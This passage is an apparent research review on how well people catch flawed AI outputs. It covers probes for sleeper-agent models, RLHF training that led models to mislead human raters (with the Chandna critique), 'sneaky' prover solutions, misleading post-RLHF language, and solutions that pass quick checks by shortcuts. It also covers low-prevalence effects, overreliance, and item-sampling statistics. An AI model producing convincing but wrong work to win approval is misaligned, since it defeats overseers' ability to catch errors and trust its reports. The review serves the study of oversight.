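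Wen and colleagues then checked whether a detector that works on induced behaviour also works on the unintended kind. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Other researchers had used a probe to detect the sleeper agent's bad programs with a score of 99.3%. The score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues' probe also worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model they had trained with RLHF.

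A sleeper agent's bad code depends on a trigger, and a probe may detect the model's reaction to that trigger. When a model writes a wrong program because similar programs earned approval, there may be no such reaction to detect. The model may also have no internal information that the program is wrong for a probe to find. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that a probe's success on induced behaviour is weak evidence that it will succeed on unintended behaviour.

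Human reviewers may face the same problem. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that would convince a smaller model. "Helpful" solutions had to be correct, and "sneaky" ones had to be wrong. As training continued, people with limited time judged the sneaky solutions less accurately and the helpful ones more accurately.

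The sneaky solutions are a case of adversarial selection. They are useful for testing how reviewers cope with deliberate deception, but their flaws need not resemble those left by ordinary training. The helpful solutions show that training can also make outputs easier to judge, provided that the reward depends on being both correct and convincing. Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding correctness alone produced solutions that people struggled to evaluate, which fits the uncertainty of the readers in Wen and colleagues' follow-up.

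### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna and colleagues argue that the training in the original experiment was not ordinary. They found that the code for the reading task cut each story off after a few hundred words. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. In their reruns of the original code, the trained model chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

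They then gave both models the full stories and repeated the training with the general reward. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, instead of staying near 50%.

In their summary, they attribute the whole effect to the missing text, but one of their own runs doesn't fit that explanation. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. The choice of model or prompts must therefore have mattered too. Their definition of the problem is also strict. It excludes a model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, even though that model would mislead people more.

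The programming result has fewer known problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment.

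In a reply included in the forum version, the original team says it gave the reward model limited information on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that cutting off long inputs is common outside the largest companies. The team also points out that it never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presents its setup as standard practice without mentioning these design choices.

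Imitating hurried raters is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't explain why the model should also be given too little of the story to answer the questions. The reading result is therefore best understood as a case where neither the model nor the reward has access to the correct answers. Some real tasks may be like this, but developers would normally try to avoid the situation.

People did catch fewer errors in the trained model's outputs, and nobody has shown a fault in how the team counted them. The critique is instead that these outputs may not represent what a well-run training process produces. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

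The corrected experiment also doesn't show that the effect disappears, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Their improved model still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and those errors could be easier or harder to catch than the earlier ones. In the invented example at the start of this section, accuracy rose by 20 points while the catch rate halved.

### Evidence from later studies

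Several later studies support parts of the argument, but they don't measure how training on ratings changes the catch rate of a stronger model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared model responses before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language became much more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading. These figures don't measure how often the language fools people.

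*RLHS* (2025) examines the effect of delaying people's ratings. In its human study, participants used a model's advice to decide whether to buy something and rated their satisfaction. They then received more information about the outcome and rated their satisfaction again. Training on simulated later ratings should favour advice that still looks good after the purchase. In tests outside the training domain, models trained this way did better on every measure than both the original models and those trained on immediate ratings.

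Reviewers may also become easier to mislead as their work gets harder. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass. The researchers also changed the evaluation forms between rounds, so task difficulty may not be the only cause.

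Strong newer models still produce unsound work that can pass a quick check. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with PhDs examined 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for hard science and mathematics problems. They judged that 45.9% of the mathematics solutions and 26.5% of the physics solutions relied on improper shortcuts. A reviewer who checks only the final answer would approve such a solution whenever the answer is right. The study doesn't show whether training on human ratings caused the shortcuts.

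To measure the effect on a current model, researchers could save one version from before the training on ratings and one from after, then give both the same tasks and all the information needed to do them. Reviewers would judge random samples of each version's outputs, including tasks that only one version got wrong. The difference in catch rates would show how far a test on the earlier version misjudges supervision of the later one. Without such a comparison, readers should check whether a study's errors came from the version people now supervise, because two versions with the same product name may have been trained differently.

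## How common errors are in the test

Training that improves a model makes its errors rarer, which changes a reviewer's job even if the remaining errors are no harder to see. Experiments seldom reproduce this rarity. Russell and colleagues used equal numbers of AI and human articles, Dissanayake and colleagues put defects in four of every six programs, and Oertel and colleagues put them in every program. At work, a flaw may appear in one output in a hundred. Participants in such experiments also usually know that they are looking for fakes or mistakes, while reviewers at work get no warning that an output is flawed.

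### What a flag is worth

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. The table shows her results for 1,000 outputs.

| Prevalence | Flawed, flagged | Flawed, approved | Sound, flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 180 | 31% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 198 | 4% |

Her skill and her 80% accuracy are the same in every row. But at 1% prevalence, about 96% of her flags are false alarms and she still misses one flaw in five, while someone who approved everything unread would be 99% accurate.

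The last column comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of flags that are right = prevalence × catch rate ÷ [prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

Using odds makes it easier to see why the share falls. A flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 4 for this reviewer. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 at 50% prevalence, and from 1:99 to 4:99 at 1%.

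Even excellent judges can be wrong in most of their flags when the thing they are looking for is rare. The frequent AI users in the study by Russell and colleagues caught 92.7% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 4.0% of human ones. If half the articles were AI-written, 96% of their flags would be right. If only one essay in a hundred were AI-written, 19% of their flags would be right, and a teacher who relied on such a reader would accuse about four innocent students for every guilty one. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer with an 80% catch rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for half of the flags to be right. Measuring a rate that low takes many verdicts on sound outputs, and experiments with a few dozen items per person often don't collect enough.

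### Why people miss more when flaws are rare

The table assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way at every prevalence. A real reviewer probably wouldn't keep flagging 206 outputs to find 8 flaws. If she flagged less readily and her false-alarm rate fell to 5%, her catch rate would fall to about 52%, with no change in d′, her ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones. If she only wanted to be right as often as possible, she would flag almost nothing at 1% prevalence and catch about 3% of the flaws.

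Psychologists have measured this kind of change in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports the results of a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). People missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of displays, 16% when it appeared in 10%, and 30% when it appeared in 1%. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect.

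A higher miss rate could mean that people have become less willing to report a target (a shift in criterion) or less able to recognise one (a loss of sensitivity). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. Each comparison was between a target prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity was only 0.13 standard deviations lower, with a confidence interval that included zero. The criterion shift may be exaggerated, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. The analysis also covered fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, because the other publications gave too little data.

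If this pattern holds for reviewing AI outputs, a d′ measured at 50% prevalence is a reasonable estimate of d′ at 1%, but a catch rate measured at 50% overestimates the catch rate at 1%. Instructions or rewards can make a reluctant reviewer flag more outputs, though they also increase false alarms. A reviewer who can't see the flaws needs training or better tools instead.

Inattention complicates this distinction. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people disengage from the task more often when there is little to find. Suppose the reviewer with rates of 80% and 20% approves half of the outputs without looking. Her rates fall to 40% and 10%, and her d′ falls from 1.7 to 1.0, although she is as skilled as before when she looks. Frequent lapses should therefore lower measured sensitivity. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during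 visual search* found a decline in sensitivity, but it was extremely small compared with the shift in criterion. Lapses may be more common among people who approve code all day than among laboratory volunteers.

Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in experiments that gave people feedback after each trial on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that no target was there, so they come to expect none. Without feedback, the effect can reverse. In some experiments, people sorting items into categories began to include more borderline cases in a category as it became rarer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices adjusted their criterion to prevalence only when they received feedback.

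Reviewers of AI outputs seldom learn straight away whether their verdicts were right, and judging an answer may be more like sorting than like searching a picture. Oversight studies therefore can't use the rise in the miss rate from 7% to 30% as a correction factor. The rise does show that prevalence alone can more than quadruple the miss rate.

### The radiology dispute

Radiologists look for rare targets, and studies disagree about whether rarity makes them perform worse. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) comes closest to testing this at work. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months after the last insertion,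 six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. Both d′ and c are calculated from the average rates. If the readings are treated as independent, c shifted by nearly three standard errors, but d′ changed by only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists became less willing to report cancer, but weak evidence that they became less able to see it.

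Evans and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two settings. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses, because radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory, and found better performance in the clinic. If laboratories generally make radiologists perform worse, the experiment by Evans and colleagues may understate the effect of prevalence.

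An earlier laboratory study by Gur's team found that prevalence did not affect the area under the curve, the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one. That measure doesn't depend on the reader's threshold for calling an image abnormal, so it can stay constant while misses rise. The team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in threshold. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the studies measuring different things.

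Earlier studies found that radiologists detected fewer blood clots in the lungs and fewer wrist fractures when these were rarer. But according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists accuracy unaffected by expected findings*, Warren Reed and colleagues found no change in accuracy when they varied how many abnormal images radiologists expected. Leading radiologists to expect few abnormalities may affect their accuracy less than showing them hundreds of normal images in a row.

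The results also conflict on whether people miss a rare kind of flaw when other flaws are common. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues had radiologists and novices search for three kinds of lesion, with prevalences from 2% to 40%. Novices missed all three equally often, and radiologists missed more of the most common kind. In a mobile game about airport security, however, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of that gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

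An AI model can make frequent small mistakes and very rare dangerous ones. If its reviewers behave like the players, they could have a respectable overall catch rate and still catch very few of the dangerous mistakes.

### What people notice without a warning

A participant who has to label each item as real or fake already knows that some are fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested what people notice when they haven't been told this. About 1,080 people in the UK first watched an interview with the actor Tom Cruise to get used to how he looks and talks. They then watched five short videos of him.

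- One group saw five real videos and got no warning.
- Another group saw four of the same real videos and one deepfake, also with no warning.
- A third group saw the same videos as the second, but first learned what a deepfake is and that at least one of the five was a deepfake.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the two unwarned groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. In the group that saw the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% in the group that didn't. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the deepfake could have raised the share by a few points undetected, but probably not by more than about six.

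The question was an imprecise measure of detection, since a third of the people who saw only real videos also answered yes. Among those who answered yes, both groups most often picked a real video as the odd one. The deepfake was the second most common choice in the group that saw it, so a few people may have noticed it. People who had already heard of deepfakes were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they didn't respond significantly more to the deepfake, so they seem to have been more suspicious in general without being better at spotting it.

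In the warned group, 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and 45% picked more than one video. The first figure understates how well people judged individual videos, because it requires five correct verdicts. The reviewer with an 80% catch rate and a 20% false-alarm rate would get all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). People who judged each video correctly 74% of the time would score about 22%, if their verdicts were independent. Some of those who picked several videos presumably included the deepfake, so the catch rate is probably above 21.6% and could be as high as 66.6%.

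The experiment can't show how much the warning helped, because the warned and unwarned groups answered different questions. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made people more sceptical of real videos too. That is plausible, but testing it would require asking both groups the same question, and ideally adding a warned group that saw no deepfake.

All of these results also depend on one deepfake, which a professional visual effects artist made with neutral content. A clumsy fake, or one in which Cruise said something outrageous, might have drawn attention even if viewers had not been warned. The results still show that a good fake can pass unnoticed among real videos when viewers have no reason to look for it.

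### When the researcher decides how often the AI is wrong

Experiments on AI advice have a similar problem. Participants receive an AI's answer to a question and may follow or override it, and the researcher decides how often the answer is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. These correspond to missed flaws and false alarms, respectively.

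A reviewer can use good judgment and still follow wrong advice. Suppose each question has two options, so that overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer, and the reviewer flags 80% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice. When half of the advice is wrong, she should override whatever she flags, because 80% of her flags are correct. When 1% is wrong, overriding the advice she flags would replace a right answer with a wrong one 96% of the time. Unless she can check further, her best choice is then to follow all the advice, and an experimenter who looked only at the wrong advice would record 100% overreliance.

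Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. Some people could consult a chatbot, and hidden prompts made it accurate on some puzzles and faulty on others. Daily AI News' *Cognitive surrender leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* reports that the chatbot was wrong half the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that in the first of three experiments, people were right 46% of the time without the chatbot, 71% when it was accurate and 31% when it was faulty. Those who opened the chat followed over 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

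Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The follow rates support that description, but whether surrender does any harm depends on the chatbot's error rate:

accuracy with the chatbot = 71% × (share of answers that are right) + 31% × (share that are wrong)

With half of the answers wrong, this gives an accuracy of 51%, five points higher than people achieved alone. With 5% wrong, it gives 69%. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, the chatbot would lower their accuracy only if it was wrong more than 62.5% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't inherently irrational when the AI is statistically superior.

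Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. They asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which models trained mostly on text tend to get wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, they declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask for its advice. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76.

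Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used wrong advice because following AI advice is usually rational, so a drop in refusals could have reflected sensible trust if the advice had been correct. Their study shows that having an answer available makes people less willing to say they don't know. It can't show how well people tell good advice from bad, because almost none of the advice was correct, which leaves no way to measure a false-alarm rate. The participants also had little reason to expect an assistant that was nearly always wrong, and several newer models answered most of the same questions correctly.

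The error rate can also determine which of two interfaces looks better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 75% of the AI's advice was correct. With a plain interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With a richer one, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The table shows how often people would respond appropriately, by following correct advice or overriding wrong advice, at other error rates if these percentages stayed the same.

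| Share of advice that is wrong | Plain interface | Richer interface | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.6% | 75.3% | +8.7 |
| 25% (as tested) | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% | +0.6 |
| 75% | 49.8% | 45.9% | −3.9 |

The richer interface mostly made people follow the AI more, which helps when the AI is usually right. Their ability to distinguish good advice from bad, measured by d′, was about 0.3 with the plain interface and 0.4 with the richer one. The paper likewise concludes that its interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they judged it.

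A researcher can also set a high error rate indirectly by selecting difficult items. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model got 76 of them (62%) wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance, but people did no worse with assistance even on the questions the model got wrong. The average gain over all 122 questions was about 10 points. If the model had been wrong on only 10% of questions and the two effects had stayed the same, the average gain would have been about 16 points.

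People rely less on an AI tool when they see it fail more often, though perhaps they adjust too little. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it was worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. By that standard, people relied on the tool far too little when it failed 10% of the time and only slightly too little when it failed half the time, though they may have doubted their ability to write a good prompt, which would justify lower bids.

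### Building prevalence into the design

A researcher can measure the effect of prevalence by showing different groups the same flawed outputs among different numbers of sound ones. If one group sees 10 flawed outputs among 20 and another sees the same 10 among 200, a difference in catch rate can't come from the flaws themselves. The obstacle is the amount of work, since at 1% prevalence a participant has to judge 1,000 outputs to see 10 flawed ones. Evans and colleagues avoided this by adding a few cases at a time to radiologists' regular work, so that each radiologist saw only about eight added cases. A company could do the same with its code reviewers if it stopped the planted flaws from reaching users.

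Practice and feedback need as much care as the prevalence of errors. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets in later blocks where targets were rare. A warm-up in which half of the outputs are flawed could therefore raise the catch rate in the main test. Feedback after each verdict could lower that rate, and would be unrealistic unless reviewers get such feedback at work.

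Studies can report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately with no extra effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests ways of making people think before they accept an AI's writing, reports one rate for errors that people missed and another for needless doubts about sound outputs. Readers can put these two rates and the prevalence of errors in their own workplace into the formulas for accuracy and for the share of flags that are right. This assumes that reviewers there would behave as the participants did. Readers can't make even this rough adjustment if a paper gives only overall accuracy.

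An unwarned condition requires more participants, because once people are asked about errors, they know what the study is about and can't give another unprompted verdict. The researcher can give everyone an ordinary task, such as using an AI summary to answer a customer, and record whether they correct or question anything in the summary. Half of the participants would get a warning about errors first, and half of each group would get a summary with no flaw. Comparing the four groups would show whether the warning helped people find flaws or only made them more likely to doubt any summary.

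## How many items to use and how to analyse them

An experiment that plants one flaw in one AI summary measures only how people respond to that summary, not how they respond to flawed summaries in general. Similarly, the experiment with a single Tom Cruise deepfake couldn't show how often people notice deepfakes. Using more items helps, but the analysis also has to account for the differences between them.

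### Why items are a sample

Psychologists who study language and memory encountered this problem early. Suppose 50 people remember 20 nouns better than 20 verbs. A standard test compares this difference with the variation between people to judge whether 50 other people would probably show it too. But the experimenter wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, and the difference might disappear with 20 other nouns and 20 other verbs.

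The test treats people as a random factor, a sample of those who might have taken part, and words as a fixed factor, as if no other words mattered. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised researchers who treated their words as a fixed factor but generalised their results to the whole language. Simonsohn traces the argument to a 1964 paper by Coleman but considers Clark's version more influential.

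Tests that allow for variation between people but not between items, or the reverse, can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, such tests reported an effect at least ten times as often as they should have, which would be at least half the time with the usual 5% threshold.

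Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analysed language and memory experiments, according to Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), who also tried to correct common misconceptions about it. Social psychologists paid less attention, and *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) still called the problem "pervasive but largely ignored".

Treating items as fixed is correct when the conclusion covers only those items, as when a company wants to know how well its reviewers handled last month's 40 riskiest outputs. A paper about "people's ability to detect AI images" has to generalise to images it didn't test, so its analysis shouldn't treat the items as fixed.

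### The margin of error with people and items

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out models for experiments in which both people and items vary. In a crossed design, every person judges every item. Leaving out any experimental conditions, the model for one verdict is

verdict of person i on item j = overall average + person effect + item effect + residual

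A right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The person effect is how much better or worse person i is than average, and the item effect is how much easier or harder item j is than average. The residual covers the rest, including luck and any special difficulty person i has with item j.

Each part averages out over a different number of observations, which gives the approximate variance of the study's mean accuracy:

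variance = person variance ÷ people + item variance ÷ items + residual variance ÷ (people × items)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose accuracy varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 10 items, the middle term alone gives a standard error of 15 ÷ √10, or about 4.7 points, however many people take part. With 100 items, it gives 1.5 points.

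The table adds the other two terms for an invented study in which accuracy averages 70% and varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. A verdict is either right or wrong, so its total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves a residual standard deviation of about 42 points. When people judge only some of the items, the residual variance is divided by the total number of verdicts.

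| People | Items in the study | Items per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 points |

With 10 items, increasing the number of people from 50 to 1,000 reduces the standard error by only half a point. Keeping 50 people but giving them different selections from a pool of 100 items nearly halves the standard error, and nobody has to judge more items than before.

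Many researchers calculate a score for each participant and base the margin of error on how much those scores vary. For the study with 1,000 people and 10 items, this gives a standard error of 0.5 points and a 95% margin of about ±1 point. For a conclusion about other items of the same kind, the margin should be about ±11 points, partly because ten items give only a rough estimate of how much items vary.

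A study with 10 flawed and 90 sound outputs has 100 items, but its catch rate depends on only 10.

### How much items really differ

A researcher can estimate the item variance by taking the variance of the items' observed accuracies and subtracting the part that chance would produce. In the pilot of *Sure Enough to Share?*, the observed standard deviation was 16 points and chance would produce about 11, so the estimated real standard deviation is about √(16² − 11²), or 12 points. With that spread, the 42 videos in the main study would leave a standard error of about 1.8 points, even with unlimited participants.

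The differences were larger in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. If each of the six tasks had one silent defect, those two figures imply a standard error of at least 9 points for the overall rate of 39%. That standard error applies when generalising to similar defects in other programs, which the researchers did not do.

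*Creating a digital poet* (2026) found no such differences between poems when people judged whether each was by a human or an AI. According to a model that let both people and poems vary, they called 52% of the AI poems and 54% of the human ones human, and the estimated variance between poems was effectively zero. If that is right, ten poems would do as well as a hundred. But the standard error of the comparison corresponds to only about 300 verdicts, too few to rule out moderate differences between poems. A researcher who hasn't run a pilot shouldn't assume that items are equally difficult.

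Items can also vary more than people do. Judd and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 26% of the variance, and differences between people accounted for 15%. Another 33% came from how particular people reacted to particular faces, and the rest was error.

### Choosing the number of items

Variation between items sets a minimum number of items for estimating a single accuracy figure. If accuracy varies across items with a standard deviation of 15 points, a standard error of 2 points requires at least (15 ÷ 2)², or about 56 items, before allowing for variation between people.

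In a comparison, the number of items limits statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Suppose a researcher compares two kinds of item that differ by half a standard deviation, and 30% of the variance in responses comes from the items. By the formula Judd and colleagues give, a study with eight items in total has at most about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, even with unlimited participants. With 32 items, the limit is about 70%. In one field they mention, studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

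If people and items vary by similar amounts, adding to the smaller sample usually helps more. Judd and colleagues give the example of a study with 300 units in one sample and 10 in the other, where adding 10 units to the smaller sample helps much more than adding them to the larger one. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* reports that detecting smaller effects may take more than 100 items, but that tired participants may give less valid answers.

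The solution is to show each person only part of the set. Judd and colleagues describe 30 people who each give 15 responses. The study has 15 items if everyone sees the same ones, 45 if three groups of ten each see their own 15, and 450 if everyone gets a separate set. Making 450 items may be too much work for a film-maker but is easy with an image generator, although checking the ground truth of 450 programs would still be a lot of work. *PANEL* (2026), an open-source platform for studies of AI outputs, lets researchers set how many items each participant sees and can randomly assign them in a balanced way.

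When an experiment compares two conditions, such as work with and without training, each item should appear in both. Suppose a researcher tests people on 25 images before training and 25 different ones afterwards. If the difficulty of the images has a standard deviation of 15 points, chance differences in difficulty between the two sets have a standard error of 4.2 points, which could easily hide a modest gain or create the appearance of one.

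*Generative AI Literacy Training*, a training experiment with intelligence analysts, avoided this problem by dividing its images into two halves. One group was tested on the first half before training and the second half after, and the other group took them in the reverse order. Differences in difficulty between the halves therefore cancel out. The choice of images still adds uncertainty only because training helps more with some images than with others.

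### Analyses that allow for items

Several recent papers account for differences between items in their analysis. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), which tests people who answer questions with the help of an AI search assistant, includes random effects for both participants and questions. *Human Factors* analyses response times with random effects for participants but not for portraits, so its estimates of how response times differ between real and AI portraits may look more certain than they are. Its pool of 210 images limits this problem.

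*Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of whether people think a human made the AI art they like, uses three further checks:

- It calculates standard errors that allow for similarities between judgments by the same person and between judgments of the same picture.
- It repeats the analysis with one picture left out at a time, which would reveal a result that depends on a single picture.
- It estimates the effect separately for each picture and then summarises those estimates with a model that allows them to differ.

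The second check is easy to carry out and to understand. Removing one of ten items can change an average catch rate of 60% by at most about 7 points, so a fall to 48% would mean there is an error in the calculation. If a reported difference between two groups disappears when one item is removed, the paper's conclusion depended on that one item.

### The risky shift

In the 1960s, social psychologists built a large literature on one set of items. James Stoner found in a 1961 master's thesis that groups made riskier decisions than their members made alone. Psychologists named this effect the risky shift and usually measured it with the *Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire*, which has 12 invented dilemmas. In one, Mr B has a severe heart condition and can either give up many of his strongest habits or have an operation that might cure or kill him. Participants imagine advising him and indicate what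 chance of success would justify the operation.

Stoner's participants were all male graduate students of industrial management, who might not have wanted to seem timid in front of their peers. According to *The Risky Shift*, a teaching text from the University of Sussex, Wallach, Kogan and Bem therefore repeated the experiment in 1962 with people who cared less about risk-taking. They found the same shift, which was still present two to six weeks after the discussion, and suggested that people in a group feel less personally responsible for the outcome. Explaining the shift became one of the most intensively researched topics in social psychology that decade.

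The replication addressed the worry that the sample of people was unusual, but not the possibility that the sample of dilemmas was. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) reports that the literature relied almost entirely on one set of items, which researchers later found to be highly unrepresentative. Groups became more cautious on other dilemmas. Psychologists replaced the risky shift with a broader idea, group polarization. The textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* explains that discussion among like-minded people exaggerates their existing leaning.

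Groups did tend to become bolder on the dilemmas used in the early experiments. Researchers were wrong to generalise this result to group decisions as a whole, and more participants would only have made that conclusion look more secure.

Westfall and colleagues recommend that a replication use new but comparable items as well as new people, and often more items than the original. Another option is to add new items to the original ones. If the old items give the old result and the new ones don't, the difference can't be due to the new participants. Miller and colleagues repeated their test of AI faces with the same 200 faces. They could have added other faces from the same generator to check whether the effect extended to them.

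### Stimulus plots

A stimulus plot shows the result for every item, usually ordered from lowest to highest, next to the range that chance would produce if all items had the same true value. When the items are ordered this way, that range slopes upward. For example, if five people each toss a coin 20 times, they probably won't all get ten heads, so ranking their results will produce a slope even though the coins are identical. A plot is evidence that the items differ only if its slope is steeper than chance would produce.

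Suppose people judge 20 AI images, with 100 verdicts on each, and catch them 60% of the time on average. They might be mediocre at judging every image. If each image had a true catch rate of 60%, the observed rates for individual images would typically run from about 51% to 69%. But the average would also be 60% if people caught 12 of the images 90% of the time and the other eight 15% of the time. A reviewer would then need to know what those eight images have in common.

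Simonsohn shows that an average can hide how much results vary between items. In the experiment on revealing secret misdeeds, the average acceptability rating was 3.20 for intentional misdeeds and 2.55 for unintentional ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 pairs of stories. It was reversed in one pair, in which a woman surprised her husband with opera tickets, either because she had kept them secret for months or because she had forgotten to put the date in their calendar. This isn't a misdeed, so the pair may not belong in the test.

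In another experiment, 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. They chose Black partners about equally often in both poses (23% and 22% of the time), and the original paper concluded that pose made no difference for Black partners. The stimulus plot showed that pose made a significant difference for about half of them, but in opposite directions. Participants chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one. Simonsohn and his colleagues asked for the photographs a couple of times to look for a reason but did not receive them.

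A reader can check a plot from a detection or oversight study for items that nearly everyone gets wrong. The flaw in such an item may be invisible, or its ground-truth label may be wrong, as with the poem labelled "AI" that ChatGPT had copied from Chaucer. Two separate clusters of items may reflect two generators or two kinds of error. These explanations are guesses until someone tests them on new items, because people can nearly always think of an explanation for the most extreme of 20 results.

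### Bias that more items don't remove

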